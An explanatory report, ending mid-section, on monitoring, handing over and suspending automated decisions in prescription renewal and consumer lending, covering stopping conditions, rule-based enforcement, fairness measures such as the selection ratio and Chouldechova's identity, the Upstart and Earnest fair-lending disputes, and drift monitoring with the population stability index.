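# Monitoring and suspending automated decisions in medical treatment and lending

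## Automated treatment and loan decisions, and what it means to suspend them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that someone approves without real review. Hospitals, clinics and lenders increasingly use such decisions to renew prescriptions, rank patients by risk, and approve or refuse loans. Automated decisions are quick and cheap, and they treat similar cases the same way. This consistency is also a danger, because a fault in the software repeats in every similar case until somebody notices it.

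An "ethics switch" is an arrangement that monitors automated decisions for harm or unfairness, refers doubtful cases to a person, and can stop the software from making decisions altogether. The phrase is not an established technical term. Engineers, regulators and legal scholars study these functions separately and under several names, so it is clearer to define the switch by what it does.

### From a score to a decision

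Most of these systems start from a model, a program trained on past cases to estimate how likely something is. Its estimate for one person is called a score. To turn a score into a decision, the organization has to add a threshold, the score at which the answer changes, and a rule for what happens on either side.

Take an invented lender that receives 10,000 applications for consumer loans a month and decides them by model. The model estimates p, the probability that an applicant will not repay. Suppose the lender earns $400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $3,600, on average, on one that the borrower does not. Lending then makes money on average when

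(1 − p) × 400 > p × 3,600

which is true when p is below 400/4,000, or 10%. The lender puts its threshold there, so an applicant with a score of 8% gets the loan and an applicant with 12% does not. A few fixed rules override the score: no verified identity, no loan. If managers lowered the threshold to 9%, they would start refusing everyone between 9% and 10% without touching the model. A complaint about "the algorithm" may really be a complaint about that choice.

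Another example is an invented clinic whose system approves routine prescription renewals. When a patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablets for years asks for more, the software checks the record, estimates the chance that a doctor would object, and sends the renewal to the pharmacy if that chance is under 1%. The clinic relies more on fixed rules than the lender does. The medicine must be on an approved list, the dose must match the last prescription, and controlled drugs are excluded. The threshold is also stricter because a wrong approval can injure someone, and the clinic cannot offset an injury with fees the way the lender offsets bad loans with interest.

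### From advice to full automation

Some automated systems only show a score on a screen, while others make decisions that no person sees. The arrangements in between differ in who has to act before a decision takes effect.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Clinical example | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides, with a score or suggestion to hand | A nurse sees a patient's risk of deterioration | An underwriter reads a credit score with the rest of the file |
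| Human in the loop | Approves each decision before it takes effect | A doctor signs each renewal that the software drafts | A loan officer confirms each refusal that the software proposes |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can intervene | Renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews them afterward | The model decides most applications and a supervisor follows the results |
| Full automation | Nothing, in the ordinary course | An insulin pump adjusts the dose from a glucose reading | An online lender approves and pays a small loan in minutes |

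The number of levels in an autonomy scale is a matter of convenience. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes a five-level scale for surgical robots, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has one more. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match the form of human oversight to the risk. They place a person in the loop where a timely judgment can prevent harm, and on the loop where occasional intervention is enough. They add a "human in command", who keeps final authority over the system and its purpose. The power to suspend the system belongs with the person in that role.

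The boundaries are less firm in practice. A doctor who signs 200 drafted renewals in an hour is formally in the loop but is hardly reviewing anything. European device law has the same problem. It separates software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this distinction is based on the manufacturer's intended purpose, while the software's real influence depends on how clinicians behave.

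A real renewal service shows how a system is meant to travel along the range. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4 and covers about 190 medicines, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes. The state set aside certain rules so that the company could run the trial. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The software verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the old label, checks a prescription network for anything more recent, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and overdue tests. It may not start a new treatment or renew a controlled drug. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and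 the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterward. From then on they look at a monthly sample of 5–10%, which is close to full automation. (By November, in Nonalgorithmic's account, the first two counts applied to each group of medicines separately.)

Progress along that path was slow. About three months in, the trial was still in its first phase, with no serious safety incident on record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July. Company data for January to September show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, roughly a quarter. Utah nonetheless added three more pilots in October, one of which covers first prescriptions for acne, according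 to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

### How much hospitals and lenders automate

Recent surveys count institutions and uses of AI rather than individual decisions, so they give only a rough idea of how much decision-making either sector has automated.

In hospitals, AI mostly advises clinicians. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), written for ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy. The 2024 survey covered 2,253 hospitals and had a response rate of 51%, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*. Among hospitals with such tools, 92% used them to forecast how inpatients would fare, according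 to Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025), and a forecast still leaves the treatment decision to a clinician. Similarly, 86% of surgical robots with US clearance work at the lowest level of autonomy, where the surgeon controls every movement, while 6% have reached conditional autonomy. Full automation in medicine exists mainly in narrow devices. *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery* gives insulin pumps as an example of an automated decision-making device.

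The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% used AI agents (programs that can carry out multi-step tasks) to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive work, such as approving customer outcomes, within the coming year. These figures, reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), probably understate how much lending is automated, because an ordinary credit-scoring model can decide loans without being an agent. The 2024 edition covered all types of AI and found some automated decision-making in 55% of uses and full autonomy in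 2%, as The Stack reported.

Two other surveys cover credit. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, and 54% of its industry respondents were at least piloting AI for credit risk modeling. Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports far higher use in a survey of 300 banks by FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. In that survey, 299 banks had AI somewhere in their credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected autonomous decisions at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft sell such systems, and a bank can count as using AI in a decision even if the AI only adds a score to the file.

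### The parts of the switch

An ethics switch has six parts, which come into play in a fixed order.

The first step is to set a stopping condition, a written and measurable limit whose breach triggers review, restriction or suspension. The lender might require the approval rate for every age group to stay above four-fifths of the rate for the most approved group. The clinic might require that doctors who recheck a sample of renewals disagree with no more than 2% of them. Aims such as "the system must be fair" and "the system must be safe" have to be turned into numbers before a program can check them.

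While the system runs, a monitor then reads its inputs, decisions and results and compares them with the conditions. When a figure crosses its limit, the monitor raises an alarm. Somebody has to judge whether the alarm is real, since approval rates and error rates move by chance from week to week.

The response to a real alarm depends on where the problem is. In a handover, a person takes over a single case while the software keeps deciding the others. In a suspension, the software stops deciding for a whole system, a site or a group of cases. For example, a clinic could suspend automated renewals of blood thinners and leave its other automated decisions running.

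During a suspension, a fallback must make the decisions instead. This can be staff, an older model or a fixed rule. Before the software is restarted, someone finds the cause of the problem, fixes it and tests the fix, perhaps in shadow mode, where the software runs and records its decisions but no one acts on them.

Handover and suspension are easy to confuse, but each is a poor substitute for the other. Handover deals with an unusual case, such as a blurred label or an applicant with income from three countries. If a data supplier starts sending the lender monthly incomes in a field that used to hold annual ones, each application looks like an ordinary one from a person with a low income. Nothing prompts a handover, and the model refuses people it should approve. At 10,000 applications a month, a week of this affects about 2,300 applicants. The lender can catch the error only with a monitor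 that looks across many decisions, and must then suspend the model to stop the wrong refusals. Suspending the model over one strange application, however, would leave staff to process thousands of ordinary ones.

Utah's renewal trial has some of these parts and lacks at least one. The software refers a case to a doctor when it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. A second program reviews every conversation for errors. Either the state or the company may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Doctronic's proposal lists the rates that the company will track, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it doesn't set a level at which renewals would stop, so when to suspend them is open to argument. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, but the program was still running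 in July.

### Kill switches, circuit breakers and related ideas

The best-known relative of the ethics switch is the kill switch, a control that only shuts a machine down at once. Banks also use the term for a means of deactivating models that cross preset boundaries, and 42% of the banks in the FT Longitude survey had not defined one. A circuit breaker in a house's wiring trips automatically when the current passes a limit, and someone can reset it once the fault is gone. Stock exchanges borrowed the name for rules that halt trading for a set time after prices fall by a set amount. Circuit breakers add two things to the basic kill switch: an automatic trigger and an expected return to service.

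CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, is closer to a complete arrangement. It lets the user or operator quickly turn the AI component off and on again while the rest of the system keeps working. CSIRO likens it to a kill switch and surrounds it with other controls. An expert can override a decision before it takes effect, a built-in guard lets the AI run only under conditions fixed in advance, and a recourse channel takes complaints and reports of near misses. CSIRO also includes a "fallback", which returns the system to its state before the decision. This can reverse a loan approval if the money has not left the bank, but not a treatment decision once the patient has swallowed the tablet. CSIRO lists drawbacks that matter in both sectors. Once the AI is off, performance depends on the quality of whatever remains, and frequent switching can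 disrupt a real-time system. The pattern's known uses are all in vehicles, including Tesla's driver assistance and Waymo's cars, where a driver at the wheel can take over one journey, but a lender has no equivalent person who can take over 10,000 applications.

In *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) define "algorithmic resignation" as an organization's deliberate withdrawal of AI assistance in certain situations. The organization builds the withdrawal into the system so that it does not depend on each employee's restraint. It may withdraw assistance because a case is unlike the model's training data or the prediction is very uncertain, because of who the user is (a junior doctor may gain more from a suggestion than a senior one), or because of a policy or professional rule. It can hide the output completely, or add a warning or an extra step before the employee sees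 it. Bhatt and Sargeant also allow for organizations encouraging the use of AI, as when a hospital prompts doctors to look at the software's suggestion.

The proposal adds the idea that the right response to doubt is often to switch off only a small part of the system, for some cases or some people. It has two limits as a model for an ethics switch. First, it concerns systems that assist a person who then decides, so it presupposes that a competent person is there. Second, when uncertainty is the trigger, the model's confidence must track its accuracy. The lender's model with the wrong income figures would be confident and mistaken, so uncertainty would not trigger a suspension.

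### Where medicine and lending differ

The same six parts serve both sectors, but the two cases differ in ways that change how each part should work.

Harm tends to appear sooner in medicine than in lending. If the clinic renews a blood thinner for a patient who has just started an interacting drug, bleeding may follow within days. A loan the borrower cannot afford does damage over months of missed payments. An unfair refusal harms the applicant at once, but the applicant rarely knows it was unfair, because the evidence comes from comparing the decision with those for thousands of other applicants.

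Medical harm is also harder to reverse. European device rules account for this in their classes. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa, but moves to IIb if an error could cause serious deterioration and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A lender can reopen a refusal, correct a record or restructure a debt, but it cannot recover a flat or car that has since gone to another buyer.

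The delay before outcomes are known affects lending more than medical treatment. A lender that treats a loan as bad after three missed monthly payments cannot identify any bad loans in the first three months, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The clinic may hear of a reaction within a week, if the patient connects it with the medicine and reports it.

Refusal and delay can harm people in both sectors, so an organization cannot treat "no" as the safe answer. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that human review can slow urgent medical decisions. Doctronic's proposal cites an estimate that patients who do not take their medicines as prescribed cost the health system $100 billion to $300 billion a year. The estimate covers every cause, not just late renewals, and Doctronic had an interest in quoting it, but a patient who runs out of heart medicine is still worse off.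 A refused borrower may miss a rent payment or turn to a more expensive lender.

A lender can hold new applications for a day while its staff look for the fault, and most applicants will lose little. If a clinic suspends prescription renewals on a Friday afternoon, some of its patients will run out of tablets over the weekend, so by that evening it needs a doctor on duty or a standing rule, such as a seven-day emergency supply.

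## Turning ethical requirements into conditions a program can check

A stopping condition has four parts: a quantity the monitor can calculate, a limit on that quantity, a time window, and a response for when the quantity crosses the limit. Principles such as "do not discriminate" and "do no harm" leave all four open, so someone at the lender or the clinic has to choose them.

For the invented lender, "do not discriminate" could mean that the model must ignore an applicant's age, that it must approve older and younger people at similar rates, or that it must be equally accurate for both groups. The lender chooses the second, because it knows its approval rates as soon as it makes its decisions. The invented clinic splits "do no harm" into one requirement about the overall quality of its renewals and another about serious injuries, because a good average can hide one disastrous renewal.

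| Part | Lender: do not discriminate by age | Clinic: do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Each age group's approval rate divided by that of the most approved group | Share of automated renewals that a rechecking doctor would have refused |
| Time window | One calendar month, for groups with at least 500 applications | A random sample of 200 renewals from the past seven days |
| Limit | No lower than 0.80 | No more than 2%, or 4 renewals in 200 |
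| Response to a breach | The credit manager investigates within two working days | The medical director reviews the disputed renewals the same day |
| Response to a worse breach | Below 0.70, or below 0.80 for two months running: the software stops refusing anyone, and staff decide those applications | More than 8 renewals in 200, or one serious injury linked to a renewal: the software stops renewing the medicines involved, and doctors take over |

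The time window is a compromise. The lender receives about 2,300 applications a week, or fewer than 400 for each of six age groups, and approval rates in groups that small vary a lot by chance. A month gives steadier figures but lets a fault continue for longer.

The limits are also matters of judgment. The lender borrowed its 0.80 limit from US employment practice. The clinic's 2% is a guess about how often careful doctors disagree over a routine renewal. If two doctors reading the same records would disagree 3% of the time, the clinic will keep exceeding its limit even when the software is working correctly.

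### Rules for single decisions

Researchers who work on care robots have developed a more systematic way to turn principles into rules, which they call SLEEC rules after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they draw on. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains the method using the example of a robot that helps people get dressed. Users, carers, lawyers, engineers and others first agree on the relevant principles. For each principle, they look for a practical stand-in that the robot can detect or act on. For example, a spoken "yes" can stand in for respect for a person's autonomy. They then write a simple rule based on the stand-in, look for cases where the rule would violate another norm, and add exceptions. They repeat the process until nobody raises a new concern.

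A finished rule has a trigger, a response, often a deadline, and a list of exceptions, each with its own response. This strict format lets software check a set of rules for mistakes before anyone installs them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a home-care robot. When the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call for emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time. A separate rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, which can conflict with the ban on calling.

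The rules can conflict even though each is sensible alone. Suppose somebody falls, declines help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. An automated check finds this conflict, and shortening the ban to one minute removes it. A different check of the rules as a whole finds a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot consent, so the robot would not call for the person who most needs it. The repair limits the ban to responsive people, so the robot also needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor that helps people from different professions write such rules and find such faults. Four people from several disciplines took part in its evaluation.

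The clinic could use the same format for handovers. When a patient requests a renewal, the software sends it to the pharmacy within an hour, unless the record shows a new drug that interacts with the medicine. It then refers the request to a doctor instead. The clinic might later add a second exception that gives a seven-day supply to anyone about to run out. Checking the two exceptions together would show that a patient could meet both, and that the emergency supply would be the dangerous option for that patient. *Normative conflict resolution* deals with a similar choice, in which a care robot giving medication has to weigh a patient's autonomy against preventing harm. What the robot should do changes with how urgently the patient needs the medicine.

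### Enforcing the rules while a system runs

Checking rules in advance does not make a working system obey them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a separate program for that purpose, called SLEEC@run.time. Their example is a humanoid robot that coaches diabetes patients through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation center. The program works in a loop:

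1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules use. "The room is too warm", for example, means 26°C or more.
2. An enforcer evaluates the rules and works out what the robot must do.
3. An executor converts that duty into tasks, which replace whatever the robot had planned.

The rules sit outside the robot's own control software, so its operators can change them without rebuilding the robot.

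The team wrote nine rules and revised them after interviews with four experts. They then ran 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the program produced the expected response in all of them, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. In further tests on artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but stayed small for sets of realistic size. The trial on a physical robot covered only one rule, and the prototype could not yet enforce time limits.

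A perfect score in these tests means that the program follows its rules. It isn't evidence that the rules are good, because the team derived the expected responses from them. In one of the nine, when a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead; if it has already done that, it asks what they want; and if the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. In the published logic, each exception applies only when all the earlier ones do. A patient who is in pain but has finished every repetition therefore gets the next exercise, and a simulation would mark that response correct. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software. A physiotherapist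 might have objected, but all four experts were computing academics who had published on SLEEC rules.

Much of this design would carry over to loans and prescriptions. A separate layer can block or redirect a decision without access to the model's internals, and a delay of 76 milliseconds is trivial when an approval takes minutes. The method suits requirements that software can check one case at a time, such as "no renewal when there is a new interacting drug".

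The rule format helps less with discrimination. The robot can detect that a room is too warm, but the lender can't tell from a single application, such as a 63-year-old's refusal, whether its model is unfair to older people. The lender could write a rule that acts on a monthly statistic, but it would first have to choose the statistic, and the format doesn't help with that choice. Townsend and colleagues note that a principle may apply differently to software that approves loans than to software used in health care.

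### Three measures of fairness

The lender's condition uses the selection ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. If the lender approves 54% of applicants under 25 and 72% of those aged 35 to 44, the group with the highest rate, the ratio for the younger group is 54/72, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths convention, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed the convention as a rule of thumb for employers, and some lenders have adopted it or a stricter version.

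The selection ratio does not account for whether applicants would repay, but other measures do. In those measures, a refusal counts as a "positive" because the model is predicting that the applicant will default.

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would repay whom the lender refuses.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would default whom the lender approves.
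- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who would in fact have defaulted.

A lender has equal error rates if its false positive rate and false negative rate are the same in every group. It has equal predictive value if its positive predictive value is the same in every group, so that a refusal is equally likely to be correct in each. A lender usually cannot meet both conditions, although each seems like a minimum requirement.

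The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that would default. Among N applicants, pN would default, and the lender refuses (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These justified refusals are a fraction PPV of all refusals, so the number of unjustified ones is (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would have repaid gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

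This is Chouldechova's identity, named after the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ. The invented groups below have base rates of 30% and 10%, and both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Would default, and refused | 240 | 80 |
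| Would repay, but refused | 60 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 60/700 = 8.6% | 20/900 = 2.2% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 90% |

A reliable borrower in group A is almost four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The selection ratio is 70/90, or 0.78, so the lender also fails the four-fifths test. If the lender could cut group A's false positive rate to 2.2% while still refusing the same 240 likely defaulters, it would refuse about 16 reliable borrowers in that group, and the group's PPV would rise to 94%, against 80% in group B. The measures agree only when the base rates are equal or the lender never refuses a reliable borrower.

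Official guidance seldom ranks these measures. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) complain that governments ask for accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias at once, then criticize a system for whichever one it lacks. Their example is a White House document that criticized a lender for charging graduates of a historically Black university more. The document left open whether this criticism would still apply if the higher prices reflected a higher risk of default. They propose that, where the law sets no priority among these goals, a system should count as "fair enough" if its developers made the trade-offs knowingly and carefully.

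That standard is generous to developers, who would be judging their own trade-offs, but it gives the lender a useful rule to follow. The lender should record which measure it chose, which ones it gave up and why. It chose the selection ratio because it cannot calculate a false positive rate without knowing whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Some unfairness involves no trade-off. Bambauer and Zarsky also discuss a medical tool that used patients' past health costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had often gone without treatment, for financial and other reasons, so they looked healthier than equally sick white patients and the tool directed less care to them. A monitor that compared the predictions with later costs might have found the predictions accurate. The fault was in using costs to measure illness, and adjusting the limit would not have revealed it.

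### Estimating race from surname and address

The lender can check its age condition because it knows every applicant's date of birth. A condition on race is harder to check. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as mortgages, so lenders have to estimate it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer credit, has relied on it when examining lenders.

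BISG starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, leaving other groups aside. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

(0.4 × 0.03) / (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.67

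If a lender estimates from surname and neighborhood that an applicant has a two-thirds chance of being Black and a one-third chance of being white, it can count the applicant fractionally in both groups or assign the applicant to the likelier one. Either way, it will be wrong about many people, including those who took a spouse's surname or live where few neighbors share their background.

These errors can hide a breach. Suppose the lender actually approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, the measured approval rates are 64% and 76%. The ratio becomes 0.84, and the lender appears to pass. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. BISG gives Black applicants the highest probability of being Black when they live in largely Black neighborhoods. If applicants there have lower incomes than Black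 applicants elsewhere, the estimated group will look less creditworthy than the real one. For some groups the estimates are too poor to use. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) leaves out American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants for that reason, so a condition based on such estimates does not protect them.

### Two disputes over what counts as a breach

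Upstart, an online lending platform, uses education data alongside ordinary credit information. In early 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that lenders' use of such data penalized graduates of colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have an independent monitor test its model. The monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, found no sign that any single variable was a proxy for race, but it did find substantially lower approval rates for Black applicants. Upstart replied that such gaps were "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

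The monitor set the limit for the selection ratio at 0.90, stricter than four-fifths. A lower ratio was not in itself a violation, but it triggered a search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that narrows the gap and still serves the lender's legitimate needs. The monitor notes that such gaps, for at least one group, are not unusual in the other credit models it has tested. Upstart accepted the limit and the duty to search, but because of the cost it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80.

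Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Suppose the current model scores 80 for accuracy, with a plausible range of 78 to 82, and a fairer model scores 79. Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model because 79 is within the current model's range. Upstart compares the two models directly. If that comparison puts the loss at 1 point, give or take 0.3, Upstart can reject the fairer model because even the low end of the estimate is a loss.

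Upstart argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax answered that developers tune the current model for accuracy, so a lender that requires any replacement to be equally accurate will rarely if ever adopt a fairer one. The firm also conceded that a court might side with Upstart. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the question unresolved.

Upstart's comparison is the better way to detect a small difference, but it cannot show whether the difference matters. That depends on how much profit a lender should give up to narrow a gap, and a lender that writes a fairness limit without deciding this has specified only half of its response.

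Massachusetts took another approach with Earnest, a student lender that agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. It also objected to two practices. Until 2017, one model used the average default rate of the applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to lose points. Until 2023, the company automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. Earnest denied breaking the law, and because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

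The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* bans the college default rate and school rank as inputs and requires a fair-lending test every year. Earnest must also define "trigger events" that call for extra tests, such as a new model, an update or a credible complaint from an employee. The terms contain no selection ratio or other numerical limit.

A program can enforce the ban on inputs exactly by checking the list of variables. But other variables may carry much of the same information, so the ban does not guarantee a fairer result. Upstart, by contrast, kept using the applicant's college. It grouped colleges by graduates' average income and adjusted the groupings so that minority-serving colleges as a group rank level with the rest. The Massachusetts terms specify when Earnest must test its models, but Earnest decides what result would count as a failure.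 Both disputes predate a federal rule, in force since July 2026, that ended liability for unintended disparities under the main US law on credit discrimination, according to Consumer Reports' *Fairness and Nondiscrimination*.

### The objection to thresholds

Arguably, none of these numbers is what people mean by fairness or safety, and the researchers behind SLEEC rules largely agree. Townsend and colleagues write that applying a principle "always involves judgement", and that rules about privacy do not capture everything that respect for privacy requires. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and treat when a set is sufficient as an open problem. Writing from industry, Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021) argue in *Beyond Fairness Metrics* that fairness measures miss the harm that comes from poor purchased data, commercial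 pressure, and the way employees use a model's output.

A threshold can also encourage evasion. The lender approves 540 of 1,000 applicants under 25, and its ratio of 0.75 breaches the limit. If it stops advertising to 300 of the weaker applicants in that group, 60 of whom it would have approved, it then approves 480 of 700, or 69%. The ratio rises to 0.95, which the monitor records as a large improvement, although 60 fewer young people have loans. Relman Colfax similarly warns about marketing that screens people out before they apply.

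The usual reply is that a threshold only needs to determine when people investigate, not define fairness. A temperature of 38°C is likewise a reason for a doctor to examine a patient, but it does not settle the diagnosis. The Upstart monitorship used its 0.90 limit this way. On this view, the lender's figure of 0.80 can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful, provided the investigator is free to conclude that a ratio below it has a good explanation, or that a ratio of 0.85 does not.

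The reply works only when an alarm sounds, so it does not help applicants in a group whose ratio stays at 0.83 for years, where nobody has a reason to look. An organization therefore also needs triggers that do not depend on the chosen statistic, such as complaints, reported injuries and random checks of individual files. Human judgment can also fail when a manager under pressure finds an innocent explanation for every breach. The second, stricter limits in the lender's and the clinic's conditions guard against this because they stop the software before anyone has agreed on the cause.

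## Monitoring a model when outcomes arrive late or never

The lender and the clinic both built their stopping conditions on figures they can obtain within a month. The lender uses its approval rate, and the clinic uses doctors' second opinions on renewals. Neither shows what they care about most, which is whether borrowers repay and whether patients come to harm. Those outcomes become known late or, for some people, never, so the monitor has to work with earlier signals in the meantime.

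### Signals in order of delay

| Signal | When the lender has it | When the clinic has it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as income or dose | Immediately | Immediately | Whether the model still interprets them correctly |
| Scores and decisions | Seconds later | Seconds later | Whether the decisions are right |
| Staff overrides and complaints | Days to weeks later | Hours to weeks later | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
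| True outcomes | Three months to several years later | Days to months later, if someone reports them | People the lender refused, and harm that treatment prevented |

Broken data is easiest to detect in a model's inputs. If a data supplier switches from annual to monthly incomes, for example, the typical income falls to a twelfth of its previous value, and a monitor can detect that within a day. Scores combine the inputs according to how much the model relies on each, so a monitor that tracks scores is less likely to raise an alarm when a trivial variable changes.

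Overrides, where staff reverse the software, are the earliest signal that includes a person's judgment of a particular decision. If the clinic's doctors suddenly reject one in ten drafted renewals of a single medicine, the clinic knows to investigate the drafts for that medicine. Full automation produces no overrides, though, and a falling override rate could mean either that the drafts have improved or that the doctors have stopped reading them.

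Complaints depend on somebody recognizing a mistake and knowing where to report it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, advises hospitals to consider adding AI categories to their incident reports, training risk managers to recognize harm that involves AI, and giving frontline staff a way to flag doubtful output. Without such a category, a hospital may file a wrong dose involving AI as an ordinary medication error and never connect it with similar errors.

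True outcomes are the only direct evidence of a model's accuracy, but a hospital still has to choose the right measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its ability to rank patients by risk improved slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But its average daily error in forecasting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed this decline in the forecasts its managers use to plan beds.

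### The population stability index

Lenders commonly track inputs and scores with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the current mix of cases has moved from the mix in the data used to build the model. The lender divides its scores into bands. For each band, e is the expected share of applicants, taken from the development data, and a is the actual share this month. The index is a sum over the bands:

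PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise, so growth in one band cannot cancel shrinkage in another.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.04 |
| Medium risk | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Low risk | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.67) = 0.04 |
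| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.08 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual interpretation of the index, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one. The lender's 0.08 therefore falls below the threshold for even a small change, although the high-risk band has grown by half. At 10,000 applications a month, that is 1,000 more people in the band most likely to be refused.

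The customary limits also ignore the number of cases and the number of bands. A small clinic that sorts 90 requests into ten bands would get an index of roughly 0.1 on average even if nothing had changed. If a band is empty in one of the two populations, the index becomes infinite. In large samples, an ordinary significance test can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues with 100,000 customers, a change from 50% to 50.5% men is highly statistically significant but unlikely to concern a lender.

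Two simpler measures can supplement the index. The overlap, which is easy to explain to a manager, is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band, here 20 + 50 + 20, or 90%. The largest relative change in any band is 50% here. This measure would have shown the growth that the index missed, but it is too sensitive when bands are very small. Du Pisanie and colleagues also recommend examining individual inputs as well as overall risk. If incomes rise while existing debts grow, the two changes can cancel out and leave the average predicted risk unchanged.

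### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

After deployment, a model may face a change in the cases it handles, called data drift, or in how those cases relate to outcomes, called concept drift. The stability index can detect only data drift. Concept drift may occur without any visible change in the inputs.

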